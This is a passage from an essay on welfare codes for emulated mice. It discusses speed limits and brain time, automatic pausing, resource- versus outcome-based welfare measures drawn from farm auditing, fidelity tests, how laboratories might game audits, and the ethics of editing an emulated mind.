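There are good reasons not to put such conversions in a code. Rats are nocturnal and sense much of their surroundings with their whiskers, so a test of vision may underrate them. A person's flicker threshold also falls in dim light, but time doesn't seem to slow down when someone enters a dark room. Schukraft makes both points in *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, and gives only a 40% chance that the values roughly track felt time even in the most suitable species. Measurements also vary within a species. *Critical flicker fusion frequency*, a 2025 paper on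 the method's pitfalls, cites one range of 10 to 60 flashes a second for people and another of 50 to 90.

Most of a code for the emulated mouse wouldn't need a comparison between species, because the standard is the living mouse she came from. A comparison would matter only for limits borrowed from people, such as the 15 days. The flicker tests also provide little evidence about very fast emulations. The values Schukraft collected run from about 7 to 200 flashes a second, roughly a thirtyfold range, and they differ between brains with different structures. Raising r to 1,000 speeds up every step without changing the brain's structure.

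### A cap on speed

The simplest rule would be a maximum value of r. A cap of 1 would be easy to check and would let keepers watch an emulated mouse as they watch a living one. It would also remove one of the main attractions of emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians hope to use emulations to test treatments for brain disorders quickly. A study that followed a mouse through two years of ageing would take 17.5 hours at r = 1,000, 73 days at r = 10 and two years at r = 1. A cap also wouldn't limit total suffering, since a laboratory could run a thousand copies at normal speed and simulate as much brain time each day as one copy at r = 1,000.

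When something goes wrong in an emulation, running it faster reduces the chance that anyone will notice in time. Some people would object that speed is harmless if the emulated animal's life is good. A mouse with a working body, a companion and a good cage lives the same two simulated years at any speed, and if felt duration follows brain time, a faster run fits more good life into each real day. This objection is strong as long as everything works.

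The cap on running speed could be based on how quickly the laboratory can respond to a fault. If an emulated mouse runs at r times real speed and the laboratory takes t seconds to notice a fault and stop the run, the mouse experiences the fault for r × t seconds of brain time. If D is the longest time for which the code would tolerate severe distress, r should be no higher than D ÷ t. With D set at ten minutes, a keeper who needs one minute to respond could supervise a mouse at r = 10. A program that detects distress and pauses the run within a tenth of a second would allow r = 6,000, but only for the kinds of distress it had reliably detected in tests. An unforeseen fault could still last for years of brain time.

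### Time limits in brain time

A code could state every time limit in brain time instead of limiting speed. At r = 1,000, the one-day limit on isolation would then run out after 86 seconds. Software can easily enforce that limit, darken the cage for 43 seconds at a time, and add a new object about every five minutes to keep up a schedule of two a week.

People can't work at that pace. European law requires a competent person to check laboratory animals at least daily, which would mean every 86 seconds. A yearly inspection would be due every 8.8 hours. If the program waited for a person each time, most of the benefit of speed would be lost. A workable compromise is to automate the daily check and pause the run after every 30 days of brain time until a keeper has reviewed the record. A two-year life would need 24 such reviews, and an inspector could later examine a sample of them.

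Mogensen's doubts are a reason not to rely on brain time alone for pain, but they matter less for isolation. The one-day limit is based on changes in a mouse's brain and behaviour, and in an emulation those changes happen in brain time. If the limit also applied to clock time, a laboratory that could run emulations only at r = 0.03 would have to end each separation after about 45 minutes of brain time, with little benefit to the mouse.

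### Equal speed within a group

Two emulated mice can keep each other company only if they run at about the same speed. If one ran at r = 1 and the other at r = 1,000, the slower mouse would see at most a blur, and the faster one would see a companion that barely moved. A single program that runs both brains and the cage will normally keep the mice at the same speed. Their speeds are more likely to diverge when each brain has its own computer, since one computer may fall behind.

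The main objection to a rule of equal speed is that the whole group has to move at the pace of its slowest member, and a fault in one computer stops everyone. A laboratory might also have a legitimate reason to run one mouse ahead, for example to find out whether a drug is dangerous before giving it to the rest, but it could do that with a separate group. The rule would be much more intrusive for emulated people, because friends or colleagues might want to live at different speeds for part of the time and, unlike mice, could agree to do so.

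### Automatic pausing

A one-second network fault could leave a mouse running at r = 1,000 without sight, touch or smell for almost 17 minutes of its own time. To prevent this, the program would not calculate the next step until it had received the sensory signals for it, and the mouse would not notice the pause. The same mechanism could stop the run if the software that monitors distress crashed.

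This is the easiest of the four rules to justify, since a pause does the mouse little harm if her cage and companions pause with her. But an oversensitive monitor could interrupt an experiment hundreds of times a day, and researchers would be tempted to switch it off. Pausing also works badly for an emulation that controls a physical robot, because the robot's body would keep moving, and might fall over, while the emulation was paused. Such an emulation needs a steady speed close to r = 1.

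The code would also have to define supervision. If a person had to be watching, a keeper's ten-minute break at r = 1,000 would leave the mouse unsupervised for about a week of its own time. Only software can supervise continuously at high speeds, so the rule would protect the mouse only as well as that software did.

### Slow running and the right to real time

A mouse whose whole world is a virtual cage doesn't miss anything if it runs slowly, because the cage slows down too. But it can lose something if only part of its world stops. If a laboratory paused one mouse for an hour while its companion ran at r = 1,000, the companion would age almost six weeks and might no longer accept the paused mouse when it resumed. A very slow run may also be hard to finish. Few research projects last 64 years, so a mouse at the speed of the Fugaku model would probably outlast its funding, and might outlast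 the staff who understood the software.

An emulated person has much more to lose, because the people they care about may live outside the computer. At r = 0.03, a year outside would pass in about 11 days for the emulation. At r = 1,000, a relative who visited every week would seem to come once every 19 years. In a 2013 talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg asked whether human emulations have "time-rate rights", including a right to live in real time so they can take part properly in society outside.

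There is a good case for such a right if it means that an emulated person may choose r = 1. Without it, the computer's owner could cut them off from family, work and legal help by changing the speed. A duty to run at r = 1 would be harder to defend, since some people might prefer to run faster to finish a project, or slower to save money. Even the right to choose would be demanding, because present hardware can't run a large brain model in real time. Honouring the right would mean not starting a human emulation until a computer could run it at r = 1 and somebody had agreed to pay for it.

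The emulated mouse has no relatives or work outside, so a right to real time would do little for her. She needs protection from faults that outpace her keepers:

*The laboratory must log brain time and clock time. Limits on isolation and deprivation apply to brain time, and limits on pain apply to whichever is longer. Animals that live together must run at the same speed. The run must pause if sensory signals or monitoring fail, and after every 30 days of brain time until a keeper has reviewed the record. No run may go faster than its monitoring can respond.*

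The 30-day figure is a guess, and a laboratory's first fast runs should pause much more often. The laboratory could begin at r = 1 and raise the speed only after its monitor has detected faults introduced deliberately by staff, such as a brief loss of smell or a short break in contact with a companion. Each test would cause the mouse some distress, so it should last no longer than the monitor needs to respond.

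## Measuring what is provided or how the subject fares

An inspector can find out whether a laboratory mouse is thirsty by checking her water bottle or by watching how eagerly she drinks. Checking the bottle is a resource-based measure, which records what the keeper provides, such as space, food or company. Watching her drink is an outcome-based (or animal-based) measure, which records something about the mouse herself, such as injuries, behaviour or choices. The rules proposed so far for an emulated mouse use both. For example, her cage must contain material that can hold a tunnel, and the laboratory must measure how much she digs. A code must specify how much weight each kind of evidence carries, and experience with dairy farms shows that this is easy to get wrong.

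### Engineering and performance standards

American laboratories use a similar distinction. In the National Research Council's *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2011), an engineering standard specifies in detail the method or technology a laboratory must use, while a performance standard describes the result and lets the laboratory decide how to achieve it. AAALAC International's *Guidance Statements* cite minimum cage sizes and permitted temperature and humidity ranges as typical engineering standards.

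Engineering standards set a baseline and are easy to check, but they don't allow for a better method or an unusual animal. The 1996 edition of the *Guide* preferred performance standards because species, staff, research goals and the animals' past experience vary too much for one prescription. Performance standards require judgement, and the 2011 edition warns that they work only if the laboratory defines the intended result clearly and monitors it regularly.

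A performance standard doesn't always involve looking at the animals. If a rule requires clean cages, an inspector can swab the cage without examining the mouse. For an emulated mouse, an engineering standard might set the number of smells in the cage, while a performance standard might require her to find her nest as quickly as the original mouse did. The National Academies are forming a committee to write the ninth edition of the Guide, according to their page *Update of the Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*. The 2011 edition lists computer programs among the inanimate systems that can replace animals, so the committee could usefully state whether that includes emulations.

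### Why farm auditors turned to the animals

European rules for farm buildings limit dust, humidity and temperature but don't require anyone to measure how the animals respond, as the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) noted in its advice summary *Dairy cows and pigs*. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the use of animal-based measures* (2012), which covers dairy cows, explains that this is a weakness because the same conditions can affect animals differently depending on their age and genetics. A stall that suits a small cow may bruise a large one, so finding the affected cows requires checking them for bruises. Measuring outcomes also allows a fair comparison between farms with different housing.

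EFSA found that outcome-based measures could in principle address all the welfare problems it considered in dairy cows, although some of these measures took too long or needed special skills. It still recommended using resource-based measures as well. Outcome-based measures identify the most urgent current problems, while resource-based measures help to explain them and show what might go wrong next. A sharp edge in a pen, for example, should be removed before it injures an animal.

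Measuring a resource is sometimes a good enough substitute for measuring the outcome. EFSA's *Statement on the use of animal-based measures to assess the welfare of animals* (2012) gives the example of water, whose provision is closely related to thirst. However, water was later the most troublesome item in the largest European scheme for grading farms.

### How Welfare Quality grades a dairy farm

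Welfare Quality, a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2009, produced assessment protocols for cattle, pigs and poultry. They rely mostly on outcomes. *Overall assessment of animal welfare* (Botreau, Veissier and Perny, 2009) describes how the protocols combine the measurements from a farm visit into a single grade.

The assessor begins with individual measures, 33 of them for dairy cows. They include the share of cows that are lame or very lean, how close a cow lets a person come, and how often cows butt one another. A few measures concern resources, such as the number and cleanliness of drinkers.

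Formulas then combine the measures into scores for 12 criteria, such as absence of injuries and absence of prolonged thirst. Each score runs from 0 (worst) to 100 (ideal), with 50 meaning neither good nor bad. These scores then determine the scores for four principles: good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. At this stage the lowest score gets the most weight, so comfortable bedding cannot fully make up for tethering.

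The four principle scores decide the farm's class:

| Class | Every principle at least | And also |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 55 | Two at 80 or more |
| Enhanced | 20 | Two at 55 or more |
| Acceptable | 10 | Three at 20 or more |
| Not classified | Misses the limits for "acceptable" | |

Botreau and colleagues chose these rules after trying five versions on 69 farms in Austria, Germany and Italy. When a farm had to reach the standard for a class on all four principles, about half failed altogether. Under the version they adopted, 14% failed, 67% were acceptable and none was excellent. It also agreed better than the stricter versions with the general impressions of the people who had visited the farms.

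The classes therefore reflect what farms can achieve as well as what cows need. That is a reasonable compromise for an industry with thousands of farms, but when the first laboratory emulates a mouse, there will be no others to compare it with. A regulator would have to base the limits on evidence from living mice, and should expect to revise them.

### How drinkers came to decide the class

*Navigating the iceberg* (Heath, Browne and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a small set of items could predict a dairy farm's welfare class. It covered 92 farms in England and Wales, all classed as acceptable or enhanced. The score for absence of prolonged thirst alone predicted the class correctly 88% of the time. An assessor could have checked it in 15 minutes, and adding more measures generally did not improve the prediction.

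Heath and colleagues thought it more likely that the scoring method gave thirst far too much influence than that farmers who look after their drinkers also look after everything else. De Graaf, Ampe and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores*, tested this with data on 491 herds from ten countries. For one measure at a time, they replaced each herd's value with the worst or best in the whole collection and counted how many herds changed class.

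| Measure | Kind | Herds that dropped a class at the worst value | Herds that rose a class at the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of drinking trough | Resource | 26% | 19% |
| Cleanliness of drinkers | Resource | 23% | 8% |
| Water flow | Resource | 22% | 3% |
| Share of very lean cows | Outcome | 53% | 5% |
| Lameness | Outcome | 6% | 5% |
| Any single disease measure | Outcome | 1–2% | 0–1% |

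A herd could thus have the worst lameness in the collection and usually keep its class, while a short trough was four times as likely to lower its class. This difference came largely from the arithmetic, not from a decision that troughs matter more than lameness. Good feeding depends on only two criteria, hunger and thirst, and hunger has a single measure, which is why lean cows also had so much influence. Disease has many measures, so each has little effect on the total. De Graaf and colleagues concluded that the method needed revision, and noted that other researchers doubt whether the drinker items are a valid test of thirst.

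A scheme for emulations could easily repeat the mistake. If it grouped pain with ten other health checks but gave lighting its own group, lighting could affect an emulated mouse's grade more than pain did. A code can avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each important item and publishing no total score. Laboratories would lose a simple label to show the public, but that loss would be small if the label mostly reflected lighting.

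### Whether assessors agree

People can usually agree on the length of a trough, but judging a cow's condition is harder. *Implementing Welfare Quality® in UK assurance schemes* (Heath, Lin and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of seven professional farm inspectors who had two days of training in the protocol. In each of three sessions over about a year, they scored 20 cows for lameness, body condition, cleanliness, skin damage and signs of disease. In the last session, some still fell short of acceptable agreement on several measures. One inspector's scores for body condition were so unreliable that the researchers discarded them all.

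Even good agreement would have been limited evidence that the assessors were right. In the first session, the researchers compared each assessor's answers with those of an experienced trainer, but in later sessions they compared them with the group's most common answer, so assessors who all made the same mistake would have agreed perfectly.

Missing data caused more trouble than disagreement. The behavioural observations took two and a half hours per farm, and about a quarter of their results were missing, as were 14% of the items on the resource checklist. One missing value could prevent several later scores from being calculated, so the researchers could calculate an overall class directly for only 7% of the farms. The 88% figure for thirst therefore presumably depends partly on estimates of missing values, though de Graaf and colleagues' larger study supports the same conclusion. Heath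 and colleagues judged the protocol a useful source of measures but too demanding for certification.

Software would solve most of these practical problems for an emulated mouse. It could monitor her continuously, fill in every box and score the same movement the same way every time. But a program that misclassified freezing as rest would repeat the error on every run in every laboratory that used it. Human assessors should therefore score a sample of the recordings independently, and the laboratory should investigate whenever their scores differ from the program's.

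### What a complete log can show

Emulation helps an inspector most with checking resources. An inspector of living mice sees a cage for a few minutes and has to trust the keeper about the rest of the year. A virtual cage exists only as data, so a program can record at every step whether there is water, how much nesting paper is left and whether the companion is within reach. It can also pause the run as soon as any of these falls below the minimum.

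An inspector can also use the log to trace the smell of a companion from the cage to the modelled nose and on to the first neurons that process it. If the smell is in the cage but never reaches the brain, the emulation has not received the resource. Inspectors can't routinely check this in living animals, but they can in emulations, so a code for emulations should define each resource by the signal that reaches the brain as well as by the object in the cage.

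Even a perfect log would record the mouse's conditions and not how it responds to them, which is the weakness EFSA identified in rules for farm buildings. Outcomes would normally show this, but they are harder to interpret in an emulation. A cow's own nervous system produces her limp, while an emulated mouse's movements might not come from its emulated brain.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

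Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, built a model to show how misleading a virtual body can be. According to The Transmitter, the paper appeared two weeks after Eon Systems announced its "uploaded" fly. The model's central network was based on the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, with fixed connections, and its body was a detailed virtual fly in a physics simulator.

A worm has no legs, so nothing in its wiring corresponds to a fly's joints. The researchers used artificial neural networks to connect the worm's neurons to the fly's body. An encoder turned signals from the body into input for the neurons, and a decoder turned the neurons' activity into leg movements. The researchers trained these networks with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network step by step to earn a higher reward. The reward increased as the leg movements became more like those of a real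 walking fly. After training, the body walked realistically.

Brunton and colleagues regard the result as biologically meaningless. In their view, a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning took place in the trained parts. One reviewer for the journal eLife pointed out that they had not tried this, and asked them to test a random network or a shuffled version of the worm's wiring. Two other reviewers thought the worm's wiring might have contributed something, because the worm crawls by bending rhythmically and walking also needs a rhythm. One of them suspected that it would be harder to get a worm's wiring to produce other behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

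Whichever view of the rhythm is right, the experiment shows that a normal walk is poor evidence of a normal brain. The same would apply to an emulated mouse whose legs depended on a trained decoder. Training would reward an even stride, so the decoder would learn to produce one from whatever activity the brain supplied. If the mouse later became frightened or her feet began to hurt, her body might keep walking calmly. Conversely, unfamiliar but harmless brain activity might cause decoding errors that make her stumble, and an assessor would record a limp.

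A reviewer also asked how the researchers could have recognised that a model was meaningless if they hadn't deliberately built it that way. Controls like those proposed for the worm might partly answer this for the mouse. The laboratory could scramble the wiring of her brain, retrain the decoder for the same time and repeat the welfare test. If the scrambled version walked just as well, an assessor could learn nothing about the mouse from her gait, and the audit should leave gait out.

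A measure could pass this control and still be untrustworthy. Minnick and colleagues' virtual fly did much better with its real wiring than with scrambled wiring, although a hand-written rule seems to have steered it. An inspector would therefore also need to read the code that connects the brain to the body. Nobody knows what a scrambled mouse brain might feel, so the control runs should be few and short.

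### Fidelity before welfare

Outcome-based measures work because researchers have studied how living mice behave when they are well and when they are ill, frightened or in pain. An assessor can apply that knowledge to an emulation only if the emulation responds as a mouse would. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) calls this correspondence fidelity and proposes testing it at two levels. The paper is about human emulations, but most of its approach also applies to mouse emulations.

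The network-level tests compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which neurons fire together and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. They can expose faults that come from the software rather than the brain. If the program's time steps are too long, for example, neurons may begin to fire in artificial synchrony. An inspector could take this for a seizure in an emulated mouse, and for all anyone knows the mouse might experience it as one. Running the model again with shorter steps would show whether the synchrony disappears.

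The behavioural tests cover skills such as navigating a maze, remembering, and handling objects. The aim is to match the original, so a higher score is not better. Linssen and Koene give the example of a person with dyslexia, whose emulation should have dyslexia too. Similarly, if the original mouse always waited a minute before approaching a new object, an emulation that ran straight up to it would be less faithful, even though a welfare assessor might take this boldness for a good sign.

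Linssen and Koene want each test to be reliable (it gives consistent results whoever runs it and whenever) and valid (it measures what it is supposed to). They admit that nobody has agreed which tests are necessary or what score is good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that the field has no standard criteria, and call for tests of how emulations respond to controlled disturbances. Such tests matter especially for welfare, because a model that matches a comfortable mouse may not match one in pain. But running them would mean subjecting both the living mouse and her emulation to the same mild discomfort, such as a puff of air or an unpleasantly warm floor.

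A code should require these tests before it accepts any outcome as evidence. If an emulation failed them, nobody could tell from its behaviour how it was faring, so the laboratory should not run it awake for longer than it takes to find the fault. Failure would not show that the emulation feels nothing, since a flawed copy might suffer more than a good one. Passing would be necessary but not sufficient, as Linssen and Koene say of even the most comprehensive set of tests. The laboratory would also have to repeat the tests after every change to the software and at intervals during long runs, because an emulation that can learn will gradually become less like the original mouse.

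### An audit of the example mouse

Suppose the emulated mouse passed her fidelity tests a month ago and an inspector now examines one day of her life, using three measures of each kind. The results look good:

| Measure | Kind | Result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Resource | Available for 24 hours | Drinking may not reduce her thirst signal |
| Nesting paper | Resource | Ten grams supplied | The paper may not warm her modelled skin |
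| Company | Resource | Another mouse within reach for 23 hours | The companion may bully her or keep her from the nest |
| Gait | Outcome | Even stride, no limp | The decoder may produce an even stride whatever she feels |
| Nest | Outcome | As good as the original mouse's | She may have built it before a problem began |
| Return to the experimental compartment | Outcome | Enters within ten seconds | The laboratory may have restored her to a time before the experiment |

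If, early that morning, an error in a stored file doubled the strength of the synapses carrying pain from her feet, all six results could stay the same. The log would still be accurate about the water, the paper and the companion. Her decoder would keep her stride even, and her nest would date from the night before. She would enter the compartment readily because the reset would have erased her memory of what had happened there.

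The distance the emulated mouse walks would probably be a better measure than her gait. The decoder controls her legs, but her brain should decide whether to set off, provided the scrambled-wiring control confirms it. If she covered a quarter of the distance that the original mouse covered in a similar cage, something would be wrong, but the inspector would not yet know what, because fear, illness or a dull cage could all have this effect. EFSA notes that such unspecific signs can still be useful for screening, especially when assessors collect them repeatedly.

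The inspector could then ask for a diagnostic test that would be hard to match in a living animal. The laboratory would start two copies from the same moment and block the pain signals from the feet in one of them. If that copy walked much further, foot pain would be the likely reason the other walked less. Activity in the pain pathways could serve as another outcome measure.

Each of the other doubtful results has its own follow-up. The inspector should check that drinking makes the subject less willing to work for more water, that her nest is made from paper supplied that day, and that its warmth reaches her skin. The inspector should also watch which mouse gives way at the nest entrance. Testing whether the subject avoids the experimental compartment is worthwhile only if the run has continued without a reset since the experiment. With these additions, the audit would take more of an inspector's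 time than the original six checks, but much of the work could run automatically.

### Gaming the audit

The audit described so far assumes an honest laboratory, but a scheme can reward the wrong improvement even when nobody cheats, as Welfare Quality shows. Botreau and colleagues describe a farm that scores 35 for feeding, 55 for housing, 20 for health and 50 for behaviour, which places it in the "acceptable" class. Raising health from 20 to 54 would help the cows a great deal but leave the class unchanged, while raising behaviour from 50 to 55 would move the farm up to "enhanced". Under the adopted rules, health could fall to 10 without changing the farm's class.

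Laboratories would be more tempted to offset poor welfare in one area with improvements in another if their subjects were emulations, because some improvements would take almost no effort. A laboratory could add a second water bottle or double the floor area in a minute, while repairing a faulty pain pathway might take months. Separate minimums for pain, company and the other important items would at least prevent it from using gains in one to make up for a failure in another.

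A laboratory could also choose what the inspector sees. An inspector on a farm can walk through the whole herd, but a laboratory with a thousand copies of one mouse could show only the calmest, or load a state saved on a good day before the visit. The code should require inspectors to pick runs at random from a register of every run the laboratory has started. The sample should include runs that ended early, since the laboratory may have stopped them for going badly.

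Once engineers know that nests count towards the welfare score, they can train the decoder to build better ones. This is Birch's gaming problem applied to welfare, and it could happen without bad intentions, since a team that sees a poor nest may assume that the hands need more training. The laboratory should therefore finish training the body before the welfare tests begin, and record what it rewarded. The laboratory might also raise the mouse's scores by altering her brain, and behavioural tests alone would not reliably reveal this.

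Inspectors could keep some tests secret, such as placing an unfamiliar object in the cage without warning. But the laboratory's log would record the object and how the mouse responded, so each test would stay secret only until its first use. Inspectors would need a steady supply of new tests, and someone would first have to try each one on living mice to establish a normal response.

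## Changing the mind instead of its conditions

If an emulated mouse keeps scratching at a floor she can't dig, the laboratory could give her virtual sawdust. It could also try to find and silence the neurons that make her want to dig. Either change might stop the scratching, and a code that measured only her frustration would permit both. The edit could well be cheaper, because the laboratory would make it only once, while realistic sawdust uses computing power on every run.

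Farmers have long altered animals to suit their housing. They trim hens' beaks so that pecking does less damage, and cut off piglets' tails because pigs in barren pens bite them. Both operations hurt, and neither gives the animals anything else to do. European law forbids routine tail docking, but the practice remains common. A newer idea is to change what animals can feel or want. *No Pain, No Gain?* (Devolder and Eggel, 2019) uses the philosopher Paul Thompson's term "disenhancement" for altering an animal to fit its surroundings, often by removing a capacity.

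### The blind hens

Hens in large flocks sometimes pull out one another's feathers or peck weaker birds to death. In 1985 A. Ali and K. M. Cheng described a line of hens, blind from hatching because of a natural mutation, that did neither. The blind hens also laid more eggs than sighted hens and ate less. According to *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014), no commercial breeder took up the idea of using them. Philosophers have argued about the idea ever since. Thompson (2008) called the problem a conundrum. As *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* explains, the arguments seem to favour creating such animals, but most people intuitively think it would be wrong.

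Ryan and Weary (2023), in *Public attitudes toward the use of technology*, asked 747 Americans and Canadians to each rate one of three proposals from 1 (very wrong) to 7 (very right). Blind chickens scored 2.5 on average, farm animals engineered to feel nothing scored 2.6, and meat grown from cells scored 3.7. The last two proposals would produce meat without suffering, so people apparently objected to more than suffering. Ryan and Weary suggest that some may have minded the loss of pleasure. Sandøe and colleagues point out that a majority's dislike of a practice doesn't show that it is wrong, though legislators would have to take it into account.

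### The argument for altering the animal

The case for disenhancement rests on three premises:

1. Only an animal's feelings count towards its welfare.
2. The alteration removes a bad feeling without causing others or taking away good ones.
3. Nobody else is worse off.

If all three are true, the altered animal is better off than an unaltered one in the same conditions, but the alteration may still be wrong. Sandøe and colleagues compare it with the enriched cages that some egg farms use, which may be the least bad system available and still be the wrong choice if they delay a better one. Someone who cares only about feelings can reject blind hens for the same reason, provided that a better system is likely and using the hens would delay it.

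Supporters of disenhancement therefore usually add that conditions will not improve enough. *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver, 2009) proposes engineering farm animals to suffer less because Shriver doesn't expect enough people to give up factory-farmed meat. *Genetic Disenhancement and Xenotransplantation* (Rodger, Hurst and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for pigs raised to supply organs to people. These pigs have to live in specially protected buildings, and staff take them from their mothers after a week. Regular painkillers, which Moen and Devolder have discussed for factory farms, might damage the kidneys intended for transplant. Rodger and colleagues would alter the pigs only if nothing else could eliminate their suffering.

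*Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* argues that disenhancement does nothing about the oppression of farm animals. Devolder and Eggel, who propose using altered animals in research, compare this to giving methadone to people addicted to heroin. Both reduce harm while the underlying problem continues, and people can still work to end that problem.

The comparison suits farms and animal laboratories better than emulations. A farmer who wanted to give every pig straw and space might have to rebuild the farm, whereas an emulated mouse's cage is software that the laboratory wrote and can change. A laboratory that can afford to emulate a whole mouse brain can rarely claim that it had no alternative to editing that brain.

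### Whether the alteration works

Later research on blind hens cast doubt on the second premise. Sandøe and colleagues, some of whom ran the experiments, report that nearly 30% of chicks blind from hatching died in one experiment, compared with 4% of sighted chicks. Blind birds weighed less, walked into things, circled and pecked at the air. They spent less time close to other birds, although chickens are highly social. Adults blind from hatching spent 8% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21% for sighted adults, which suggests that the blind birds still had the urge to peck but found less to peck at. The 1985 hens may have looked well off only because the sighted hens beside them were injuring one another so badly.

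The evidence on engineered loss of pain is more encouraging. Pain has a sensory side (where it is, how strong it is, whether it burns or aches) and an affective side (how unpleasant it is). Shriver notes that people with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain, report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. He describes mice that lacked two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, which help strengthen connections in that region after an injury. These mice reacted to heat as quickly as other mice, but after an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked the paw much less over the next few hours. When researchers injected a drug into the anterior cingulate to make up for the missing enzymes, the licking returned.

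In another experiment, mice without a small protein called P311 responded normally to heat and pressure but didn't learn to avoid the place where they had received formalin. Perhaps the injection no longer felt unpleasant, or perhaps the mice had just become worse at learning from pain, which Shriver accepts could happen in altered animals.

Editing an emulation in this way would also create a loophole. Learning to avoid a place where something hurt is one of Birch's signs of possible sentience. A laboratory could edit out the unpleasantness of pain in an emulated mouse, then argue that the mouse no longer showed this sign and so needed no protection. Whether a code covers an emulation should therefore depend on tests of the unedited model.

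### Objections if the alteration works

An edit that did exactly what its maker intended would be hard to oppose on the feelings view of welfare. The animal scientist Ian Duncan, quoted in *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness*, holds that welfare depends on what animals feel and that neither health nor fitness is necessary for it. Dawkins's definition of welfare, as being healthy and having what one wants, also offers little protection, because a mouse that no longer wants to dig has what she wants on a bare floor. Sandøe and colleagues make the same point about any theory based on satisfying preferences, because removing a preference does not frustrate it. Someone who counts pleasure as part of welfare can still object that the animal has lost the enjoyment of satisfying the preference.

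The functioning view counts strongly against creating blind hens, since chicks that can't find food lose weight and die. It offers less protection to an emulated mouse, whose virtual body can survive without digging or avoiding injury. The natural-living view gives the clearest objection to changing an animal's mind. John Webster, quoted by Sandøe and colleagues, calls a stall that prevents a sow from behaving normally an insult to her telos, or essential nature, even if nobody can show that she is stressed. But the philosopher Bernard Rollin, who did much to popularise the idea of telos, saw no moral problem in changing an animal's nature to make it happier. "Telos is not sacred," he wrote, because what matters is the interests that follow from it. A code that protects natural behaviour must therefore specify the original mouse's behaviour, since an edited mouse would have a different nature.

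People who value an animal's integrity object to such changes even if the animal never notices them. Sandøe and colleagues answer that nobody has explained why a change should matter morally if it doesn't matter to the animal or to anyone else. *The dignity of diminished animals* (2017) adds that the normal capacities of a species are only a rule of thumb for judging welfare, and that this rule fails for altered animals. These replies are strong enough that a code should not restrict edits on grounds of integrity alone.

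An objection based on autonomy or rights has more force for emulations than for hens. Breeding a blind hen takes sight from no one, because a sighted chick would have been a different bird, but blinding a sighted hen deprives her of something. Silencing the emulated mouse's urge to dig is more like blinding a sighted hen, since the mouse had the urge before the edit. If the laboratory made the edit before the emulation first ran, it could argue that this particular mouse never had the urge, but the emulation is still supposed to reproduce an animal that did. Hadley argues that altered animals will keep some preferences unless they are completely unconscious, and that those preferences can create moral obligations for us.

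In *For their own good?*, Monsó and Hintze imagine a pig, Wilbur, engineered to be incapable of unpleasant feelings, and ask what else he might lose. His pleasures might be weaker without any contrast. He might never become absorbed in a difficult task, because a task is only a challenge if it can also frustrate or worry him. *Animal Morality* adds that an animal that can't feel distress can't feel sympathy. Monsó and Hintze admit that their claim about absorption is speculative and that good and bad feelings may be largely independent, in which case Wilbur would lose less. Their best argument, which doesn't depend on these psychological claims, is that Wilbur may be better off than farmed pigs are now but could be worse off than an ordinary pig in a good pen.

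### Three edits of the example mouse

The three views of welfare agree about some edits and disagree sharply about others:

| Edit | Feelings | Functioning | Natural living | What a code should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pain during one procedure | Better | Little change | Little change | Allow it |
| Remove the drive to dig | Less frustration, perhaps less pleasure | Little change | Worse | Forbid it as a substitute for sawdust |
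| Fix mood at contented | Better, if it works | Worse, because she ignores danger | Worse | Forbid it outside approved experiments |

#### Blocking pain

Blocking pain during a procedure is a form of refinement, and the mouse's normal responses return afterwards. In an hour, she misses little pleasure and few useful lessons. The block may also improve the results. Devolder and Eggel point out that untreated pain causes stress and can stop animals eating, both of which affect data.

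One proposal would permanently remove the unpleasantness of pain, but only if altered animals were no worse off than others, including in how people treated them. Staff might handle an animal roughly if they believed it couldn't suffer. A laboratory that can switch an emulation's pain off and on has little need for a permanent change. The main exception would be a run that models a painful lifelong disease, where the pain might have to stay off throughout.

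#### Removing the drive to dig

Mice dig to make shelter, to find food and perhaps to explore. An edit might remove the digging movements but leave some of these motives, as blindness apparently left hens with an urge to peck. The mouse would then be frustrated and would have lost the behaviour that showed her frustration. If the edit removed the motives too, she would lose an activity that living mice work hard for. Someone who holds the feelings view might accept that loss if nothing else could end her frustration, but the laboratory could give her something to dig.

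A code should still let a neuroscientist silence these neurons to learn what they do. The experiment would have a time limit and an approved purpose, and the sawdust would stay in the cage.

#### Fixing mood

Views differ most about a mouse whose mood is always "contented". If she really is contented all day, anyone who counts only feelings must say she has a good life, possibly a better one than any living mouse has. The worry about contrast is too speculative to overturn that conclusion.

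A practical objection is more convincing. Nobody knows exactly which activity makes a mouse contented, so a programmer could easily produce a mouse that only looks relaxed. The mouse's behaviour would not reveal the mistake, because preference tests and demand tests work only if she likes some things more than others and acts on it. Devolder and Eggel see an advantage in altered animals because reviewers would have less harm to weigh against an experiment's benefits. If a mouse's mood were fixed, reviewers might find no harm in any experiment on her, even though nobody could check that the edit had worked.

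Correcting a fault is different. If corrupted data had made the mouse persistently fearful, returning her mood to its usual range would be treatment, and her mood would still change in response to what happened to her.

### What a rule on edits needs

A code for emulations could say directly when an operator may remove a need instead of meeting it:

*A laboratory must improve the conditions before it alters the mouse. It may block pain during a procedure and repair faults. It may not remove a drive or fix a mood to make poor conditions tolerable. It must keep an unedited reference copy and a log of every edit. It may not house an edited mouse in conditions that the unedited mouse would reject.*

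The reference copy has to be the first working version. If a laboratory compared each edit only with the version before it, many small edits could each pass and together produce a very different mouse. Rollin, whom Shriver quotes, proposed a similar comparison for engineered animals, which should be "no worse off than the parent stock" would be without the engineering. But almost any edit looks good if the unedited animal is in a terrible cage, so the comparison should be with the unedited mouse in a cage that meets the code.

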